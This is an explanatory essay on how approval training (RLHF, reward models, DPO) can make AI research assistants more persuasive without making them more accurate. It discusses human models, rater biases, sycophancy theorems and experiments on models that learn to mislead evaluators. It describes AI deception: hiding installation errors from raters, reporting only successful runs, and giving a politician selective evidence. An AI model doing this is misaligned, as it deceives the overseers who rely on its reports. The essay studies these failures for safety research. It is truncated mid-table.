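# Why training on human approval makes persuasion hard to remove from AI research assistants

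## The proposal to remove persuasion and the objection from approval training

AI research assistants are language models that answer technical questions, summarise papers, write code and suggest experiments. Companies train them partly by having people rate their answers and then making answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Approval training is any method that rewards a model for outputs that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly.

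Some proposals for using AI research assistants safely would remove only their ability to persuade their overseers. The assistants would still answer research questions, including questions about the safety of other AI systems. A natural objection is that training on human approval would bring the skill back. This training makes an assistant useful, but it also teaches the assistant to persuade, because it rewards whatever convinces the people giving approval.

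### Why persuasion is the skill to remove

A system that only answers questions can do little until a person acts on its recommendations by funding the experiment, merging the code or approving the next model for release. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen describes influence over people as a critical juncture in many other risks, including loss of control over AI systems and the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from the developer's servers. Weakening that influence would therefore reduce several risks at once. The case for doing so applies even if the AI has no hostile aims. A mistaken system will usually do less damage if it argues badly, because its readers are more likely to check its claims.

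*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), an essay about AI advice in government, describes persuasion that relies on earned trust rather than pressure. In its main example, a busy politician has an AI with a long record of surprising and correct advice. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. Other sources agree, but they all trace back to the AI, and when the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The essay suggests that such persuasion often requires only selective evidence, not an explicit lie, but acknowledges that it does not defend this point at length. It also assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive and that the government has taken no precautions,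 so it is not a forecast. The situation still applies to research with few changes, because a laboratory that has benefited from an assistant's advice on two hundred experiments has little reason to check its advice on the next one.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. Across four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts. According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length, which suggests that the systems won largely by knowing more and presenting it faster. Tom Stafford, a Sheffield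 psychologist cited by Techdirt, sees this as an encouraging sign of human reasonableness, because facts persuaded people. The finding complicates the proposal to remove persuasion, because research assistants are also meant to provide broad knowledge quickly.

Stafford's reassurance also depends on the facts being true. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed philosophy paper, argues that AI will far exceed human persuasiveness within our lifetimes and that technical difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful.

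Much of the dispute depends on four terms that people often conflate in ordinary speech. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Explanation is communication that helps the reader judge whether a claim is true. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the reader's judgement instead of informing it. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* classifies sycophancy as reward hacking, in which a model exploits the feedback mechanism to gain superficial approval.

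Persuasion is by far the broadest of the four, since both a sound proof and a threat can persuade. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, uses the word just as broadly and warns that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. A writer who reports only true facts, but only those that support one side, falls somewhere in between. This makes the proposal hard to test, because its supporters want to remove manipulation and keep explanation, and an experiment that counts how many people changed their minds does not by itself separate the two.

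### How developers make an assistant

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the network over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. Nobody rates anything at this stage, but people wrote the text, largely for other people, and it includes advertisements, sermons, court pleadings and forum quarrels. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on how present training methods might end in an AI takeover, lists "intuitive psychology" among the things a network learns simply because they help it predict many genres.

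A pretrained network continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about a chemical reaction, it may produce another question, as if continuing a list of exam questions. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example answers written by people or existing models and train the network to imitate them.

Preference training usually comes next. Raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, compare answers to the same question and say which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters preferred. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers use a reward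 model because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). In both cases, the training signal is based on people's opinions of the answers.

Training on verifiable rewards doesn't rely on human opinion. It uses tasks whose results a program can check, for example by running unit tests on code, checking a formal proof line by line, or comparing the answer to a sum with a stored solution. The developer rewards the outputs that pass, and a confident tone doesn't help a proof pass.

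Real assistants are trained with a mixture of methods. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it starts with a pretrained base model, then applies supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, then reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. Cotra compares a model trained on such a mixture to an employee whose boss relies on sales figures. The boss takes an objective measure into account but still makes the final judgment. OpenAI also reports making five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in roughly the model's first year. Each included new post-training, the usual name for all training after pretraining. A commercial assistant therefore tends to go through approval training repeatedly.

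### Human models and the independent audit

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay that predates today's chat assistants, argued for capable AI systems that know little about people. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, wrote it with Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. By a human model they mean any model, inside an AI system, of what people want, approve of or do, or of how they think, such as an accurate predictor of whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval. A human model captures the procedures, and when a system optimises hard against a procedure, that procedure can stop measuring what it was meant to measure.

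Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a city that wants an AI to design its mass transit system. The developers, who are fairly confident in the AI but not certain, run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, first on invented data about a city and then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the developers should go ahead with the real city depends on how much the system knows about people. If it knows about tunnels and timetables but very little about what impresses planners, a design that looks good is probably good, because the system had no way to aim at impressing them. If it also knows what planners approve of, the design may be good or may only appeal to the planners. The planners can't tell which, because their own judgement is the only test.

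Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 designs are sound and 80 flawed, and that the planners accept 18 of the sound ones. If they also accept 8 of the flawed ones, then 18 of the 26 accepted designs are sound, or 69 per cent. Now suppose a system tailors the flawed designs to what planners look for, and 40 of them pass. The share of sound designs among those accepted falls to 18 in 58, or 31 per cent. It falls because the flaws now lie where the planners do not look, even though the planners are as careful as before.

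Kumar and Garrabrant describe what is lost here as an independent audit. In their account, a human model raises the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the system's outputs and the process that audits them. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. The score still indicates something about how well the student knows the subject, but it becomes less informative as it rises.

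Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in construction. Developers may misunderstand their own design or write bugs into it, and so build something slightly different from what they intended. This matters because "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A helpful adviser and a manipulator both need an accurate model of how people reason, what they overlook and how they respond to a given behaviour. The manipulator can also use it to hide its activities or get into systems that people thought secure. A small error in a system without such knowledge leaves it far from manipulating anyone.

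Even without human models, the audit is imperfect. When developers find a flawed design in the sandbox, they reject it, debug the system and try again. Over several versions, this favours systems whose flaws the developers fail to notice, even if no version was trained on approval. Kumar and Garrabrant regard this outer-loop selection as weaker and less worrying than selection inside training, because it happens less often. A team that keeps one version out of sixteen has made the equivalent of four yes-or-no choices, whereas reinforcement learning may act on many thousands of scored answers. But outer-loop selection is hard to avoid altogether, because a developer who never discarded a bad version would be giving up on quality control.

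Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human preferences are the most convenient source of information about what behaviour is useful. Without them, somebody has to specify each task without mentioning people, which is difficult for many tasks. A transit system, for example, is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Kumar and Garrabrant present their arguments as reasons for more research on the approach and say that other considerations may outweigh them.

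The 2019 essay is about systems that never acquire human models, and it says an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. Every current language model is trained on human text. Removing persuasion after that training would leave most of the model's knowledge of people in place and remove, at best, its ability or tendency to use that knowledge on the reader. The audit argument therefore holds in part for such an assistant. A reader can put more trust in an answer that looks right if the system is bad at making wrong answers look right, but how much more depends on how thorough the removal was.

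### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, disagreed with Garrabrant in a conversation published in August 2021. He granted that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, but objected that avoiding such models would mean giving up human oversight of the system's thinking. Developers can reward a system for its results alone, which for a task in physics may carry little information about people. They can also give feedback on how the system reached those results, and reject reasoning that looks dangerous or deceitful. Shah thought this feedback could make the system a good deal safer. But it also teaches the system about the people giving it, because no one has a rule for good reasoning that is free of human habits.

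Shah began the conversation believing that the task mattered and that where the feedback came from hardly did. He came to accept the point about feedback on reasoning, and by the end he held only that the task matters most. Supervising the reasoning of a physics system would greatly increase what it learns about people, but it would make almost no difference for a system that does sales or marketing.

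Garrabrant's argument had changed since 2019 and now rested mainly on what overseers can see when they inspect a system's internal workings. With enough research, they might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He had little hope that they could tell whether a system was thinking about people in order to help them or to manipulate them. A complete ban on thinking about people would at least give inspectors a rule they could check. He acknowledged that a ban also carries a safety risk, because a system that does not learn from people how to reason must find its own way through a long search, and the result may be alien and hard to understand. He wanted research on both approaches because their risks differ in kind. Shah thought the approach based on human oversight was far more likely to succeed and would not have moved resources away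 from it. He also doubted that a much more capable system would stay ignorant of people, since it could learn about them quickly if it had any goal that made them relevant.

Garrabrant and Shah disagree mainly about how well people will be able to oversee a system that understands them, and neither had evidence that could settle the question. Their exchange still has fairly clear implications for the narrower proposal to remove persuasion. An assistant for AI safety research has to reason about people, because much of the research concerns how people supervise machines and how machines might deceive them. Its developers therefore can't use Garrabrant's checkable rule that the system should not think about people at all. They are left with the distinction he thought hopeless and with Shah's remedy, human feedback on the system's work. The objection from approval training starts with that feedback.

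### The objection in numbered premises

1. Raters cannot fully check the answers they rate.
2. Where raters cannot check, they tend to favour the more convincing answer, correct or not.
3. Training on ratings strengthens whatever raters favour.
4. A research assistant owes its usefulness to that training.
5. So if a developer removes persuasion and still wants a useful assistant, the removal will not last.

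The claim that raters cannot fully check answers is empirical, and how far it holds varies by field. Even in research, where people ask an assistant what they do not already know, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a reader may be able to follow a proof they could not have written. The claim is strongest where checking needs a scarce expert or a long experiment, or where nobody agrees on what a correct answer would be, as in much of philosophy. Finding out whether an answer was right may also be expensive, whereas asking annotators whether it convinced them is cheap.

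Whether raters prefer convincing answers is also an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from experiments with paid raters. Cotra makes a strong version of the objection. She argues that deceit earns a higher reward than honesty in many situations because people make systematic errors of judgement, and that a capable enough model that understands its own training will come to exploit those situations knowingly. The objection doesn't require the model to do this knowingly, because a model can acquire a confident tone, or a habit of leaving out inconvenient results, just because answers with those features scored better, even if it has no representation of its raters' mistakes.

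Approval training makes highly rated outputs more likely by definition, and the mathematics of reward only makes this exact. It is an empirical question whether a model gets better at being correct or at being convincing, and how fast. Raters favour both, and an answer is often convincing because it is correct. Which one improves, and how quickly, depends on which is easier for the model to learn and on how often raters catch mistakes.

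The argument is most vulnerable to changes in technique in its claim that a useful assistant needs approval training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training, with the greatest progress in areas such as mathematics, programming and the natural sciences. This supports the claim that a pretrained model alone is not enough, but it does not show that approval is the part of post-training that matters, because mathematics and programming are also the areas where a program can most easily check the answers. If verifiable rewards can supply most of what a research assistant needs, a developer can drop much of the approval training, and the objection becomes much weaker.

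The objection also has a logical gap. Its four premises imply that approval training will bring persuasion back only if some of that training happens after the removal, and a developer could remove the skill last and then leave the model alone. The objection therefore needs a further empirical premise, that developers keep training their models. OpenAI's five updates in a year suggest that they do for commercial products. A laboratory that froze its research assistant after the removal would avoid that pressure, but it would be using an ageing model. When it eventually replaced the model, it would still choose the successor by looking at what each candidate wrote, so it would face Kumar and Garrabrant's outer-loop selection instead of the stronger kind.

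## How human ratings become a reward for convincing answers

The objection assumes that training on ratings strengthens whatever raters favour. In RLHF this happens in steps. An answer's correctness influences how a rater judges it, the rater's judgment influences the reward model's score, and the score influences how often the trained model writes similar answers. Each step depends on correctness only through the step before it, so training does not penalise mistakes that raters never notice. Researchers call the language model a policy in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The base policy is the distribution before this training.

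### The rating a hurried person gives

Raters look for ways to make their work easier. They can recognise fluent writing at a glance, but checking a factual claim may take a search. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how different errors affect ratings. Crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group rated the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misreported source material lowered it much less.

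As an attention check, the experimenters sometimes swapped in an answer to a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the swap had not made them any less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer, which then influences how they judge particular errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously or with authority, then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all the answers, rated assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. This doesn't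 show that confidence raised the ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. The missed errors are better evidence, but the experiment used old models, and the researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

More ratings will cancel out some of these failings but not others. If tired raters choose at random, a large enough dataset will still show which answer people generally prefer, but if they all favour the more fluent answer, more data will only give a more precise estimate of that bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about stress and distressing material, which may shift the judgement of a whole workforce in the same direction. Quality checks based on agreement between raters would not catch such a shift, because the raters would agree. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan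 for testing it but no data yet. The statistical point still holds for any shared bias, including a preference for confident prose.

### Fitting the reward model

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and says that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

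P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model's internal numbers until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters choose polished answers over plain ones in 73 of every 100 otherwise equal pairs, a well-fitted reward model will score the polished answers about 1 higher.

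The formula has no term for correctness, which affects the scores only where it affected the raters' choices. The reward model can't distinguish a preference for accurate answers from a preference for answers that sound accurate unless the data contain pairs in which one answer is more accurate but the other sounds more accurate.

Reward models still show such preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, four at or near the best available, on questions with known answers. Some answers began with a short expression of doubt, and the others were direct. A sound reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6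 per cent on average.

Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer, and the models then favoured that suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The researchers could reduce the penalty for hedging by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. The same technique failed for agreement with the user because it removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind. Most of these tests used questions with checkable answers, which give a reward model its best chance of detecting an error, so they may understate the problem in open-ended research.

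### Training the policy against the reward

The developer now trains the policy to score well on the reward model. Unlimited training of this kind tends to go wrong, because the policy finds odd answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base policy. For each prompt, the policy tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy, base policy)

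KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from where it started to increase its reward. The pressure also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

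This problem has an exact solution. The best policy keeps every answer the base policy could write and reweights it by its reward:

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β r(y)) / Z

The normalising constant Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is the average of exp(β r) under the base policy. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 at pressure 1 and 7.4 at pressure 2. Real training algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) only approximate this solution.

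### Which behaviours grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to work out which behaviours training will increase. Let g be any measure of an answer's behaviour, such as 1 if it agrees with a user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't. Their central theorem states that

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the base policy, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The proof is short. Under the new policy, the average of g is the base policy's average of g × exp(β r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves a fraction whose numerator is exactly the definition of a covariance. So a behaviour becomes more common when, among the answers the base policy already writes, it goes along with high reward. Nothing in the theorem requires the reward model to value the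 behaviour for its own sake. A behaviour that merely accompanies something rewarded will grow too.

When an answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the theorem takes a simpler form. If p is the share of the base policy's answers that show it, then

change in p = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β r) among answers that show the behaviour and m₀ the average among those that don't. The sign of m₁ − m₀ decides the direction. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split and shrinks to nothing when it always or never behaves that way. A model that is sure of a fact, whatever the user thinks, therefore has little sycophancy on that question for training to amplify. Optimisation strengthens a habit that some answers already have and does not create one from nothing.

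A small p, however, gives only limited protection. Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀. Suppose a persuasive style earns 1 point and the base policy uses it in one answer in a hundred. At pressure 1 the share rises only to 2.7 per cent, but at pressure 5 it reaches 60 per cent. If a developer removes persuasion but leaves a trace like this, approval training can in principle bring the style back, at a speed that depends on the pressure. In practice a policy learns from the answers it writes during training, so a style that appears once in a billion answers may never be rewarded.

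Under weak pressure, agreement grows or shrinks depending on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few outstanding answers can matter more than the average, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the result. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user earns 1, while 19 in 20 corrections earn 0 and the remaining one earns 3. At pressure 1, m₁ is 2.7 and m₀ is about 2.0, so agreement grows. At pressure 2, m₁ is 7.4 and m₀ is about 21, so correction grows. More optimisation can therefore reduce sycophancy if the reward model gives very high rewards to even a small share of honest answers.

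The same reasoning applies to best-of-N, a simpler use of reward models in which the developer samples N answers from the base policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. With this method, a behaviour increases when it correlates with a high rank among the sampled answers, and a larger N gives more weight to the very top of the ranking.

Shapira and colleagues apply this argument to sycophancy, and applying it to persuasive style extends their work. The mathematics is the same because the theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, but whether persuasive style correlates with reward is a separate empirical question.

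### A worked example with polished answers

Take an imaginary research assistant whose answers are correct with probability 0.6. Independently of that, they are polished with probability 0.3, where polish stands for any feature that makes an answer more convincing without making it more likely to be true. Polish earns 1 point of reward, the pressure is 1, and rewards add up. If raters can check the answers, correctness earns 2 points. If they can't, it earns 0. The exact solution then gives these shares of all answers:

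| Kind of answer | Before training | After, raters can check | After, raters cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished | 18.0% | 49.4% | 32.3% |
| Correct and plain | 42.0% | 42.4% | 27.7% |
| Wrong and polished | 12.0% | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| Wrong and plain | 28.0% | 3.8% | 18.5% |

Approval training works well when raters can check the answers. The share of correct answers rises from 60 to about 92 per cent. The share of polished answers also rises, from 30 to 54 per cent, but nearly all of them are correct. When raters can't check, the polished share rises to the same 54 per cent, but the correct share stays at 60 per cent. More of the assistant's mistakes are therefore convincing, as answers that are both wrong and polished rise from 12 to about 22 per cent of the total.

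In the example, a reader who accepts polished answers and rejects plain ones would have accepted 30 per cent of the wrong answers before training and would accept 54 per cent after it. The share of wrong answers that a rater accepts as correct is called the false positive rate.

The result depends on polish and correctness being independent, which they often aren't, because someone who understands a subject usually explains it better. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of correct answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones are polished, which again makes 30 per cent overall. Training on polish alone then raises correct answers from 60 to 67 per cent of the total, even though raters can't check any of the answers. It also raises answers that are polished but wrong from 6 to 11 per cent. Rewarding convincing answers can therefore make an assistant more accurate while making its remaining errors harder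 to spot, and an evaluation that measured only accuracy would show only the improvement.

### How a bias in raters enters the reward

The reward for polish in the examples is an assumption. Shapira and colleagues trace where such a reward would come from in the case of sycophancy. They compare answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can show whether raters favour agreement.

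For each mixed pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. They then average over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters accurately and the data are unlimited, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers, so a positive average means that agreement grows under weak pressure. If the model is only roughly right, agreement still grows as long as the average exceeds a bound that depends on the size of the model's errors.

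An average of log-odds can favour the answer that loses a majority vote. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is blatant. Agreeing answers still win about 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the nine mild preferences add 0.36 to the average log-odds and the one strong rejection subtracts 0.46, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. If persuasive style works the same way, raters who almost always reject one kind of convincing falsehood can offset their mild preference for many others. This helps only with the kinds of falsehood raters can expose, and a policy may learn to avoid those while still producing the rest.

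Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than separate raters do, but they don't test it. The same arrangement might also reward persuasive mistakes, for a different reason. A researcher who asks a question because they don't know the answer is poorly placed to catch a polished mistake, even if they started with no mistaken belief. A separate rater with more expertise would do better.

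### What happens with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreement. Their prompts combined factual questions with either a user's doubtful guess or a challenge to the model's previous answer. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, half by a model told to support the user and half by a model told to correct any mistake. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

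On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward than the corrections. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, so larger models did no better within the range of sizes tested. On the remaining prompts, the corrections earned more, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there.

The researchers tested the theory by splitting the prompts according to whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, then running best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less so where it favoured correction. They also compared a model before and after PPO training and found more sycophancy afterwards. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the change fairly well for the behaviour it was built for. In theory, a suitable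 penalty on agreement would cancel the increase, but the researchers have not tried their penalty in training.

The experiment's instruction to support the user may also have made the answers warmer and more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured gap may be a reward for that style. This makes sycophancy harder to measure, but it is relevant to the objection about persuasion because it hints that reward models favor style as well as sycophancy. The experiment was not designed to separate the two, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from style.

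There is also evidence that a biased reward model does not always produce a biased policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters against one of the reward models that had scored direct answers above hedged ones. The trained model's stated confidence in its answers and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, both stayed at their starting levels. This is consistent with the covariance theorem, because a reward for directness affects a policy only to the extent that directness varies with reward among the answers that policy writes.

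To shorten answers, Lamparth and colleagues added a penalty for length. As they increased it, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on the open-ended questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty had worked. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages hedges because they make answers longer.

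This result weakens the claim that approval training always makes a model sound surer than it should, at least for a small model and a recent reward model. But it also shows that suppressing one rewarded feature can push a policy towards another. Anyone who penalises flattery or a confident tone would therefore need to check what replaces it in the trained policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found too little reported on any of them to rule out such a substitution.

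### Raters who see only part of the work

In the cases so far, raters saw the whole answer but failed to check it. An assistant that runs software or conducts experiments is harder to judge, because raters can't see much of its work. Even a patient and perfectly logical rater can judge only what appears in the log or the final report.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever course of events has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF ignores the difference between what happened and what the rater saw. Given unlimited data, and provided that the same events always produce the same observations, it trains the policy to maximise how good its work looks to the rater (apparent value) rather than how good it is (true value). Overestimation error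 is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when there is no such gap and is averaged over everything the policy does.

The paper defines two failures by comparing a policy with some reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and its apparent value is higher too.
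- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true value is also lower.

Neither definition requires the policy to intend any deception.

Overjustification is a problem even though it gives the rater more accurate information. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time discussing what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour proving how much work they did, the adviser learns more about last week, but the project suffers.

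The paper's main theorem is that when this naive kind of RLHF produces a policy that looks optimal to the rater but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look optimal. Apparent value equals true value plus overestimation error minus underestimation error. The policy that only looks optimal has higher apparent value and lower true value than the truly optimal one, so it must have more overestimation error (deceptive inflation), less underestimation error (overjustification) or both. The argument also applies to DPO.

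In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. It can install CUDA normally or hide any error messages from the installation. The rater sees only the log. If CUDA doesn't appear there, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure. The two methods look the same when they succeed, so which one is rated higher depends on how the rater interprets a log that doesn't mention CUDA.

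In an illustrative example, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, the same failure with the error hidden is worth −6 because the user will lose time finding it, and an untouched system is worth 0. A trusting rater who sees a log with no errors and puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 per cent will value it at −0.6. Hiding the error then looks 4.4 points better than showing it, although it is really 1 point worse. A suspicious rater who puts the chance at 90 per cent will value the same log at −5.4, which is worse than a visible error. With these values, hiding the error gets a higher rating only when the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below five in six.

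Raters who are too suspicious create the opposite problem. In another example, the assistant installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and the normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A rater who takes the empty log to mean that the assistant skipped the job will reward it for producing a needlessly long one. Lang and colleagues trained policies in small simulations of both examples. In the CUDA example, the switch to honest behaviour came exactly where their theory predicted, and the NumPy example matched the theory in all but four settings.

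Research assistants face similar incentives whenever readers judge them by a write-up. An assistant might run an experiment ten times and report only the three runs that worked, or add pages of checks that reassure the reader but use up the computing budget for the next experiment. The paper's further examples suggest that this pressure exists even when the assistant has done nothing wrong, because a policy can also gain by hiding bad luck or by giving something up to advertise good luck. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and others, in which human evaluators had limited time, as evidence that such behaviour arises in practice.

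A rater who knew exactly how often the policy hid its failures, and reasoned perfectly from that, would not overrate it on average. Real raters don't know this, and the policy changes during training. Lang and colleagues therefore tried building the rater's limited view into the learning process, so that the algorithm would infer what the rater valued rather than just what had looked good. This correction recovered the best policy in three of four simulated cases where naive RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the rater's choices were consistent with several different sets of values, so the algorithm could not identify the right one. The method also requires an accurate description of what raters believe when they see each possible output. This is feasible in a simulation with a handful of states, but nobody has such a description for people reading research reports.

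## Experiments with paid raters

The theory so far predicts that when correctness has little effect on the reward, RLHF will make answers more convincing but no more accurate. Testing this requires human evaluators, because a policy that earns high scores from a reward model may still write answers that any person would reject. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF and measured how often these evaluators accepted wrong ones. The researchers were looking for "unintended sophistry", in which a model gets better at making wrong answers look right without its developers intending it. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, reported a large effect. In December of that year, three other researchers argued that faults in the training set-up had probably produced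 much of the effect.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was reading comprehension, using questions from QuALITY, a dataset built on passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. The second task was programming, using problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, about 34 per problem on average.

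Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 example answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 sample programs. They then trained each model with PPO. For reading comprehension, they ran PPO twice, with different reward models. The task-specific reward model had been trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one had been trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and choose the better answer.

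The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program. The substitute's scores correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated less closely with the verdicts (0.49).

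For reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the model's answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had used a training round to remove candidates who were careless or agreed with the model blindly. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

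### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely improved in any of them. The last two columns of the table give the rates before and after RLHF.

| Reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
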